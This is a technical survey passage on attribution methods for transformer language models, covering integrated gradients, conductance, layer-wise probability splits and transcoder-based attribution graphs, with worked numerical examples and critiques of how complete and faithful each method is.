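Because of the softmax rule, LTP's token scores do not add up to the logit. On 200 prompts from Known 1000, their sum differed from the logit by an average of 73 percent of the logit's size. Jantsch and colleagues describe the loss as a small proportion, about 2.3 percent per layer, but it accumulates over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The average difference for gradient × input was 101 percent, as expected, because normalization cancels almost the whole total.

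Varying the weights gives a more direct comparison. Let $p$ be the weight of the value and up paths, with $1 - p$ left for the gate path and for queries and keys together. At $p = 1$ the method freezes every attention pattern and gate, so it is complete for a model without biases. Lower values of $p$ send credit through the softmax, where some of it is lost. Yet the ranking of tokens on Known 1000 was best with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.7, presumably because queries, keys and gates affect the output and the complete version gives them no credit.

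All of these tests use only the order of the scores, so they don't show that the missing credit is harmless. A shortfall of 73 percent would matter a great deal if we wanted to say that a word accounts for 40 percent of a logit.

The best weights also depend on what we score. For heads and neurons the best $p$ was about 0.2, and Jantsch and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. They based this choice partly on Known 1000, which is also one of the test datasets, although they report that further tasks support it. Since the softmax is the only step that loses credit, completeness doesn't determine how to divide credit between a gate and its value path. They had to choose the split by experiment, and the best split may differ for other tasks.

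Zeroing embeddings also makes the comparison less certain, because it creates unusual inputs and may favour LTP. LTP's token score is a dot product with the embedding, so it estimates the effect of setting that embedding to zero, whereas attention weights do not. Replacing tokens with other plausible words could change how the methods rank.

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing may create artifacts. They made one comparison with activation patching, scoring all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 indirect-object prompts with both methods. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. Among heads with a clear causal effect, the two methods always gave the same sign and nearly the same ranking (rank correlation 0.905). Over all heads the rank correlation was only 0.39, which they attribute to roughly 900 heads whose effects are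 too small to rank reliably.

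## Integrating along a path instead of freezing

The detach and half rules use one run of the model and fix in advance how the factors of a product share credit. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan et al.) moves the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value, without freezing anything, and credits each part of the input with the output changes that its own movement causes. The scores sum exactly to the total change in output, but they depend on the baseline and the path.

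### Why the scores add up

Let $x'$ be the baseline, $x$ the actual input, and $\gamma(\alpha)$ a path that runs from $\gamma(0) = x'$ to $\gamma(1) = x$. The fundamental theorem of calculus and the chain rule give

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

The $i$-th integral on the right is the score of $x_i$, so the scores sum to the change in output. The proof needs no special rule for softmax, normalization or gates. Integrated gradients uses the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, for which the score becomes

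$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients modifies gradient × input in two ways. It replaces the input with the difference between the input and the baseline, and it replaces the gradient at the input with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

Averaging the gradient along the path fixes several of the failures in earlier sections. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is flat at $x = 2$, but its slope is 1 over the first half of the line from zero, so $x$ gets a score of 1 instead of 0. For the query–key product $20X^2$ at $X = 3$, the score is 180 instead of 360. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, each factor gets 8 regardless of the order in which the network multiplies them, because the method uses only the gradients of the whole function.

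If only one part of the input differs from the baseline, its score must equal the effect of replacing that part. When several parts differ, the path determines how the change in output is divided among them. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and offers other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

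The Shapley value instead averages over every order of switching the parts one at a time from baseline to actual value. With $n$ parts there are $n!$ orders, and following one of them takes about $n$ runs of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that inputs with only some parts switched may be unlike the training data. This also applies to points on the straight line, since half of a token's embedding isn't the embedding of any token.

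### Several paths through one normalization

The normalization example from the section on direct logit attribution (DLA) shows how much the path can matter. The final residual vector is $a + b$, with $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$, and the logit is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length, or 0.6. The baseline is the zero vector, which has length zero, so we add a stabilizer $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ to the squared length before taking the square root. This makes the baseline logit 0.

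| Path from zero | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $a$, then $b$ | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Add $b$, then $a$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Straight line | 3.75 | −3.15 | 0.6 |

The component we add last gets a score equal to its removal effect, which is −0.4 for $b$ and 0.6 for $a$. No single order gives both removal effects. DLA's scores, 0.6 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, happen to match those from adding $a$ last.

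All four rows are complete relative to the same baseline. *MambaLIFT* describes this kind of completeness as an accounting property that does not by itself imply uniqueness or causal validity. The last row illustrates this, since its scores are several times larger than both the logit and the effect of removing either component.

### Why the straight line gives such large scores

At point $\alpha$ on the straight line, the vector is $\alpha(3, 4)$. Its direction never changes, so once the vector is much longer than $\sqrt\epsilon = 0.001$, the logit stays at 0.6. About 99.5 percent of the rise from 0 to 0.6 happens in the first 0.2 percent of the path.

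The scores of the two components keep changing over the rest of the path. At the end of the path, gradient × input gives $a$ a score of 0.384 and $b$ a score of −0.384. The gradients are larger closer to zero, because a small step turns a short vector further than a long one. A short stretch $d\alpha$ therefore adds $0.384\,d\alpha/\alpha$ to the score of $a$ and subtracts the same amount from the score of $b$. The sum of the scores doesn't change, but each score grows in magnitude without limit as the path starts closer to zero, because the integral of $1/\alpha$ does.

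The stabilizer is what stops this growth. For small $\epsilon$, the score of $b$ is approximately

$$-0.384\left(\ln\frac{10}{\sqrt\epsilon} - 1\right),$$

and $a$ gets 0.6 minus this number. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 moves the scores to 4.64 and −4.04, although the output at the actual input is practically the same. So the scores depend on a constant that engineers include only to avoid division by zero.

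A computer also has to approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5 percent, while a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and using more steps if the two disagree.

In our example this check fails badly. With 300 equal steps, each evaluated at its far end, the scores are 2.41 and −2.41, and they sum to about 0.003 instead of 0.6. Even 10,000 steps give a sum of only 0.45. Nearly every step lands where the logit is constant, and the sum misses the short stretch where the logit rises. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that for LayerNorm, with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps, the total goes to zero as the stabilizer shrinks. We could place more steps near zero, but an accurate integral would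 only give scores of 3.75 and −3.15.

### Choosing a baseline

The trouble above comes from starting at the zero vector, which is the usual baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They admit that an all-zero embedding is not a valid input to a text model, but think it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

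This reasoning is weaker for a transformer that normalizes each vector before its first attention layer. Shrinking every embedding to a hundredth of its length barely changes that layer's input, unless the vectors become so short that the stabilizer matters. Most of the path therefore doesn't reduce the information about the words that the first layer receives. This may help explain why integrated gradients performed so unevenly in the benchmarks in earlier sections.

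Any baseline also leads to low attribution for input features that are close to it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a dark object in a photograph gets almost no credit when the baseline is a black image, since $x_i - x_i'$ is close to zero. A random noise baseline avoids this, but the paper considers it no more meaningful as a reference than a black image.

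*LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients to an attention head and compares a zero baseline with one that gives every position the vector of the position being explained. With the second baseline, that position's own score is always zero because its vector doesn't change along the path. *LIG* replaces this zero with the score from the zero baseline, rescaled to fit the others. However, the other scores already add up to the whole change in output from the second baseline, so adding this score makes the total too large.

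### Integrating through the attention softmax

Inside attention there is a baseline that is easier to interpret. If all match scores are zero, the head reads equally from every available position. Franco and colleagues start from there when they rank the signals that direct a head's attention. Suppose signal $i$ adds $c_{ij}$ to the score of position $j$, and let $p_j(t)$ be the attention weights when every score is multiplied by $t$. The credit of signal $i$ for the weight on position $s$ is

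$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)dt.$$

Franco and colleagues compute this integral using the trapezoidal rule with 64 steps. Unlike an exact split of the match score, the integral assigns zero attribution to a signal that adds the same amount to every position's score.

The credits sum to the weight on position $s$ minus its equal share of the attention. But a credit doesn't measure the effect of removing a feature. In the earlier example, where two features each add 2.2 to one position's score, each feature gets a credit of 0.244, while removing either one alone lowers the weight by only about 0.09.

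*DeltaTrace* (2026) gives a formula that connects two runs of a softmax without an integral. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in the scores and $\Delta p$ the change in the weights. For each position, define

$$\ell_i = \frac{p_{1,i} - p_{0,i}}{\ln p_{1,i} - \ln p_{0,i}},$$

which is the logarithmic mean of its two weights. With $\tau = \sum_i \ell_i$, the exact change is

$$\Delta p = \left(\text{diag}(\ell) - \frac{\ell\ell^\top}{\tau}\right)\Delta z.$$

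We can test the formula on the head whose two positions hold the values 2 and −1. When its weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the output rises by 1.2, but the ordinary derivative accounted for only 0.59. With logarithmic means of 0.681 and 0.249, the formula gives a change of 0.4 in the first weight, which accounts for the full 1.2.

Averaging the softmax derivatives along a straight line between the two sets of scores gives another matrix that produces the exact change. With three or more positions, the two matrices generally differ, and they can divide the same total change differently among the scores.

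### Integrating only at the activation function

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended their earlier analysis of the attention block to the MLP that follows it. They froze the attention weights and normalization scales and applied integrated gradients only to the activation function, with a baseline of zero. Each neuron's input is a sum of token shares, $z = \sum_k z_k$, and they integrated along the straight path that scales all the shares from zero to their full values at the same rate.

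They present this as a decomposition without approximation, in contrast to the linear approximation in DecompX, and leave the effect of that approximation to future work. But in this case the integral has a simple answer. At every point on the line, the slope is the same for all tokens, so token $k$ receives

$$z_k\int_0^1 g'(\alpha z)\,d\alpha = \frac{g(z) - g(0)}{z}\,z_k = \frac{g(z)}{z}\,z_k,$$

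where the last step uses $g(0) = 0$. This is DecompX's ratio rule. The two methods treat biases differently, but they divide the activation function's output in the same way, and the ratio rule needs no numerical integration.

The rule therefore has the same errors as before. In the earlier GELU example, integrated gradients also assigns 2.524 to token A and −1.683 to token B, while their Shapley values are 1.941 and −1.100.

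Kobayashi and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on a very small BERT model and ten short inputs. The two methods largely agreed on which components change the mixing of tokens most. But Shapley values took more than 15 minutes for an input of 15 tokens, while integrated gradients took less than a second. Similar averages on ten inputs don't imply similar scores for individual neurons, as the GELU example shows.

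In a gated MLP, both branches change at once along the straight line. If the gate is a ReLU, both branch outputs grow in proportion to $\alpha$ and each gets half of the credit, which reproduces the half rule. With Swish, the split depends on the gate input. At an input of 1, the gate branch gets about 55 percent and the value branch about 45.

Kobayashi and colleagues used this method to study how MLP layers change each token's influence on each position, measured by the length of the token's share. The layers often amplified links between pieces of a word or phrase. In the third layer of GPT-2, for example, the MLP strengthened the influence of "rather" on "than". Later steps cancelled much of this effect. In most layers, the residual connection adds a vector more than twice as long as the MLP's output, and the next normalization shrinks the few coordinates that the MLP changes most. The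 shares were computed with frozen attention and scales, and the experiments did not test the findings by removing tokens.

### Conductance of hidden neurons

Integrated gradients scores the inputs, but the same integral can also score hidden neurons. As the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, each neuron's activation $y$ changes too. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a neuron's conductance as

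$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

As the input moves along a straight line, a layer's activations follow a path that is usually curved. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes conductance as a path method along the activations' path.

By the chain rule, the conductances in any one hidden layer sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ if the input affects the output only through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream after a given layer meets this condition, but the neurons of one MLP layer don't, because the residual connection carries information around them. Their sum needs another term for the residual connection.

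Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with removal in Inception, an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten highest-scoring filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across the image), switched them off one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted label's score. The correlation with the drop was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation × gradient. They consider the test biased toward activation × gradient, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative.

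A second test removed filters in order of conductance, and the classifier's prediction changed after an average of 3.7 had been removed. In another test, new classifiers were trained on a few filters chosen by each method. With five filters, average accuracy was 68.9 percent using conductance and 56.9 percent using activation × gradient. These results support using conductance to find a useful group of filters, but they come from Inception, which has neither attention nor a residual stream.

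### Dividing a probability among layers

The logit lens is a simple way to follow a prediction through a transformer. It takes the residual vector after an intermediate layer, applies the model's final normalization and unembedding, and computes a token's probability as if the remaining layers did not exist. Each result is the probability at that layer, not the change the layer made, so the results for different layers don't sum to anything useful.

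Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides the final probability itself among the layers. Let $f(h)$ be the probability that the logit lens reads from a vector $h$. The method chooses some layers, starts from an average hidden vector $h_0$, and follows straight segments through the residual vectors $h_1, \dots, h_k$ at those layers, ending at the final one. Layer $j$ gets the integral of the gradient of $f$ along the segment that ends at $h_j$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

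$$\text{score}_j = \int_{h_{j-1}}^{h_j} \nabla f \cdot dh = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1}).$$

When we add the scores, every intermediate reading appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is $f(h_k) - f(h_0)$, the change in probability.

The default estimator does not use gradients. It divides each segment into small steps and sums the changes in $f$ over them. The intermediate points also cancel here, which leaves $f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1})$ for any number of steps. The method therefore subtracts successive logit-lens readings. Nguyen presents keeping the softmax and normalization inside the integral as an advantage over freezing them, but the result depends only on the values of $f$ at the two endpoints.

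In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The table shows four tokens of the answer. Except for "anoi", each layer-16 score is the reported total minus the other scores.

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
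| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The logit lens can decode "capital" by layer 12, while much of the probability of "anoi" appears only in the last layer. But layer 12 is the earliest layer chosen, so its score covers everything from the baseline up to that layer. Other scores also depend on which layers are chosen, as Nguyen acknowledges. Without layer 15, layer 16 would get 0.78 for "anoi" instead of 0.59.

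Dividing a probability among layers also gives more credit to those that act before it saturates. Suppose the only two candidate tokens start with equal logits, and two layers, one after the other, each add 5 to the first token's logit. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993 and then to 0.99995. The first layer gets 0.493 and the second 0.007, although both made the same change to the logit.

The readout $f$ contains no attention or MLP layers, so the scores omit whatever later layers do with a layer's output. If layer 5 writes a fact that a later layer turns into "Hanoi", the scores attribute "Hanoi" to the later layer. Nguyen acknowledges this and recommends a decomposition like DLA to readers who want a layer's total causal effect, but DLA has the same limitation because it measures only direct contributions.

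Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that layer conductance scores within a single layer sum to the total change in the prediction. Nguyen also criticizes layer conductance because its scores do not sum to this total, but that criticism applies only if we add up scores from several layers, which counts the same change once per layer.

*IG-Lens* describes planned tests of the method but reports no results from them. The main test would ablate or patch the layer the method identifies as a token's onset, where most of the token's probability has become readable, and check whether this hurts the prediction more than intervening elsewhere. So far, the only evidence for the method is that its numbers sum correctly, which the telescoping proof already guarantees.

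### Path averages at the final normalization in READ

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses a path integral that does affect the scores. The method explains VideoMamba, a video classifier built on a state-space model. Instead of attention, the model uses a recurrent state that it updates as it scans the video. The classifier normalizes a final residual vector $r$ and compares it with a weight vector for each class, much as a language model computes a logit.

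The ordinary readout direction is the class's weight vector, and with it the contributions reproduce the logit exactly. But 32 to 44 percent of that direction lies along $r$, and lengthening $r$ does not change the logit because its normalized value stays the same. A contribution that only lengthens $r$ would therefore get credit without changing the logit. In our two-dimensional example the proportion is 60 percent, since the unembedding vector $(1, 0)$ has a component of 0.6 along $(3, 4)$.

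The gradient at the final vector removes this component, but it is accurate only for small changes. In VideoMamba, a typical block moves the residual vector by 24 percent of its length, and the first block moves it by 97 percent. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient over the segment that each block adds. If block $l$ adds $m_l$ to $r_{l-1}$ and $g$ is the logit without its bias, then

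$$\bar g_l = \int_0^1 \nabla g(r_{l-1} + t\,m_l)\,dt, \qquad \bar g_l \cdot m_l = g(r_l) - g(r_{l-1}).$$

The block totals telescope as in IG-Lens, but here the integral also gives a direction, $\bar g_l$, for scoring the separate contributions inside a block. Sixteen evaluation points per block are enough for the sum to match the change in the logit to within about one part in a million.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested the directions on 2,000 clips from each of two datasets. They restored regions of the video in order of score, removed them in the same order, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves, where a larger gap means a better ranking.

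| Direction | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Class weight vector | 0.373 | 0.414 |
| Gradient at the final vector | 0.384 | 0.439 |
| Path-averaged gradient | 0.390 | 0.452 |

The path average did best, slightly ahead of the endpoint gradient. When the test ranked whole frames instead of regions, the three directions were nearly tied on the first dataset, and the two gradients were tied on the second.

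READ integrates along a path only for the final normalization. It freezes the coefficients of the scan and ignores how later blocks transform the output of earlier blocks, so Trędowicz and colleagues call the token scores a first-order estimate. The method then discards weak channels and shrinks scores that are inconsistent across blocks, after which the scores no longer sum to the logit.

READ also freezes a multiplicative gate in each block, and a control experiment suggests that this gate matters a great deal. The researchers ran one clip through the model with the gates from another. The model predicted the class of the clip that supplied the gates in 88 percent of pairs on one dataset and 92 percent on the other. The researchers take this as reassurance that the method keeps the part of the block that carries the prediction. But READ gives tokens no credit for their effect on the gates.

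## Attribution graphs over learned features

The methods so far keep the model's own neurons and need a rule for passing credit through each activation function. We can avoid needing such a rule by training a second network, a transcoder, to imitate an MLP layer and using its units, called features, as the components. Once we freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales, one feature affects the next only through multiplication and addition. But the imitation is imperfect, and even an accurate imitation may work differently from the original.

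### Replacing an MLP layer with sparse features

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a list of neuron scores hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained wide networks with one hidden layer to predict an MLP layer's output from its input:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\hat x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

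Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The training loss is $\lVert m - \hat m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i$. The first term penalizes error in $\hat m$, and the second pushes most activations to zero.

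A transcoder still contains a ReLU, but each ReLU acts on a single feature, and the features are what we want to score. No nonlinear step lies between the activation of one feature and the pre-activation (the input to the ReLU) of a later one. Suppose feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and feature $t$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_t$. At the same position, $s$ adds

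$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to the pre-activation of $t$, divided by the frozen normalization scale. If a head carries the information from position $j$ to position $i$, the amount is $a_s\,A_{ij}\,(e_t \cdot W_O W_V d_s)$, again apart from the scales. In the original MLP, the same influence would pass through many neurons, and their slopes would change with the prompt.

The product $d_s \cdot e_t$ depends only on the weights. We can also compute from the weights alone how much each token's embedding would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues also examined 50 random transcoder features from Pythia-410M and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder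 features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

### Linear computation graphs

Early work on tracing features still computed attribution through the original MLP. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) did this by freezing each neuron's gate, which is the ratio rule from the section on token shares, and called the result an approximate direct contribution. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the MLPs with transcoders. In its graphs, nodes are active features and edges are linear effects under fixed attention patterns.

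They proved that the activation of a target node equals the sum of the attributions of the graph's leaves, the nodes with no incoming edges. An active ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so we can replace each feature's activation with the sum of its inputs, then do the same for those inputs, until only leaves remain. Some leaves are interpretable, such as features of the token embeddings, while others are reconstruction errors. The theorem omits encoder biases, so a transcoder with these biases needs an extra leaf for each one.

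Contributions in such a graph can be much larger than the activation they explain. In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues traced a feature that is active inside square brackets. At one token, a single earlier feature contributed 314.2 percent of the traced feature's activation, while features for closing brackets subtracted most of the excess.

Ge and colleagues also use the theorem to evaluate part of a graph, and argue that this gives the part's causal effect without an intervention. That claim is too strong, because the sum is computed as if every remaining feature stays active, but deleting part of the graph can switch a ReLU off.

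### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on both projects. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ the residual vector at layer $\ell$,

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat m^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

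JumpReLU returns its input unchanged above a learned threshold and returns zero below it. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

The replacement model is the original model with these reconstructions in place of its MLP outputs. Attention runs as usual. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, so errors can build up.

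To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and then:

- keep the attention patterns and normalization scales from that run;
- compute the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, at every layer and position;
- add those differences back as constants.

All residual vectors and logits then match the original run. The only nonlinear functions left are the features' own thresholds.

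An attribution graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the error constants and the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^\top\, J_\ell\, e_t,$$

where $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. For an output token, $e_t$ comes from its unembedding vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the original model from the position of $s$ at layer $\ell$ to the position of $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, normalization scales and MLP outputs. It is a sum over every route through attention heads and residual connections. Because the stop-gradient on MLP outputs blocks routes through other features, an edge measures only a direct effect. Indirect effects appear as paths of several edges.

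One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. Their sum, plus any encoder bias, is the target's pre-activation. (The formula for this sum in *Circuit Tracing* leaves out the source activations, but the edges defined above include them.) Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

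Training the transcoders takes the most compute, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the compute required and the method's dependence on the quality of the features as drawbacks.

### A feature with three incoming edges

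Suppose a feature has a bias of 0.1 and a threshold of 1.5. Feature P has activation 4 and weight 0.5, so its edge is 2.0. Feature Q has activation 3 and weight −0.4, so its edge is −1.2. An error node adds 0.9. The pre-activation is $2.0 - 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.8$, which is above the threshold, so the activation is also 1.8.

| Source | Contribution | Activation without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
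| Feature P | 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Feature Q | −1.2 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Error node | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.8 | | 2.5 |

Removing Q or the bias leaves the feature active, and the effect equals the contribution. Removing the error node lowers the pre-activation to 0.9, below the threshold, so the feature switches off completely and the effect is twice the contribution. Even inside the local replacement model, therefore, an edge is an exact share of a pre-activation but does not always equal the effect of removing its source node.

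If Q's edge were −1.6 instead, the pre-activation would be 1.4 and the feature would be inactive. The graph would then omit it, even though its inactivity could matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay inactive when a prompt contains a familiar name. To find what suppresses them, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and included features that were active in either.

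### What the error terms guarantee

The sums are exact in every attribution graph because the local replacement model contains only linear maps between features. They would also be exact for randomly chosen features.

The local replacement model also reproduces the original output on its prompt, however poor the transcoder is, because we define the error terms as whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. If no feature were ever active, the error terms would be the MLP outputs minus any decoder bias, and the model would still produce the original logits, but its graph would explain nothing about the MLPs. The error terms are specific to one prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only on that input.

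Even if reconstruction is perfect, whether the original network computes its answer the way the graph suggests has to be tested empirically. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in the first layer, because one feature can write to every later layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it omits the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the per-layer graph. If they also do this in the original model, the cross-layer graph has the mechanism wrong even though its sums are exact.

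### How often the replacement predicts the same token

Without error terms, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer network had the same top token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 percent for GPT-2 Small, with about 590,000 features and 79 active per token.

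*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found much higher agreement, 98.7 percent, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But it used its own task prompts, which may be much easier to predict than general text, so the figure doesn't show that the study's transcoders are twice as good as Anthropic's.

Results from image models are consistent with errors building up across layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers for all image patches. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs at once in the image generator FLUX.1. The images kept their composition and style but differed in fine details such as textures and small objects.

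### How much influence comes from error nodes

To measure how much a graph leaves unexplained, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes. They summarize the result with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the fraction of influence from the token embeddings to the output that travels only through non-error nodes.

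| Transcoders | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 18-layer model | One example | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 18-layer model | The same example | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Evaluation set | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The last row comes from *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source training library. Since the models and prompts differ, we can't conclude that its transcoders are better than Anthropic's. The first two rows are comparable and show why path length matters. If errors supply 20 percent of each node's input, a path of two edges keeps 64 percent of the influence and a path of four keeps 41 percent. Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths, averaging 2.3 on the Copenhagen prompt, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. This advantage may depend on how the cross-layer transcoders are trained, since *Cross-Layer TopK*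 found that its best cross-layer version beat per-layer transcoders by only 0.04 on the replacement score.

These scores measure shares of absolute influence, not shares of the logit. In the worked example, the error node supplies half of the pre-activation (0.9 out of 1.8), but its share of the influence is only $0.9/4.1$, or 22 percent, after we take absolute values and leave out the bias. A graph with large contributions that cancel can therefore score well even if a small error term determines whether a feature is active.

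Error nodes sometimes hide almost all of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the graph could not show which part of the request triggered the refusal.

Published graphs also omit many edges. On one acronym prompt, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. After pruning, the remaining edges no longer sum to each feature's pre-activation. Researchers simplify published diagrams further by grouping related features and leaving out parts they consider uninteresting.

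### Testing the edges with interventions

The strongest test of a graph is to change a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as predicted. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=", one path computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. This supports the idea of two separate paths. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

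In a broader test, they disabled, one at a time, every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the relative change in the later feature's activation. The test used absolute values for both quantities, so it did not check whether the graph predicted the right sign. In a related test, a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of disabling it better than its direct edge or its activation did.

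Part of this agreement is built into the method. The researchers hold MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, except for the changed feature's own contribution, and they hold attention patterns fixed throughout. A direct edge measures the same linear effect, so the experiment nearly always confirms it. The informative results are the indirect effects, where changing one feature alters a second, which then alters a third. Ameisen and colleagues make this point themselves.

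The case studies also give more favourable results than a random test would. Researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and reported the layer range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often did not change the output, so they reversed the features' signs or used larger negative multiples. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a useful control that disturbs an equal number of random features from the same layers.

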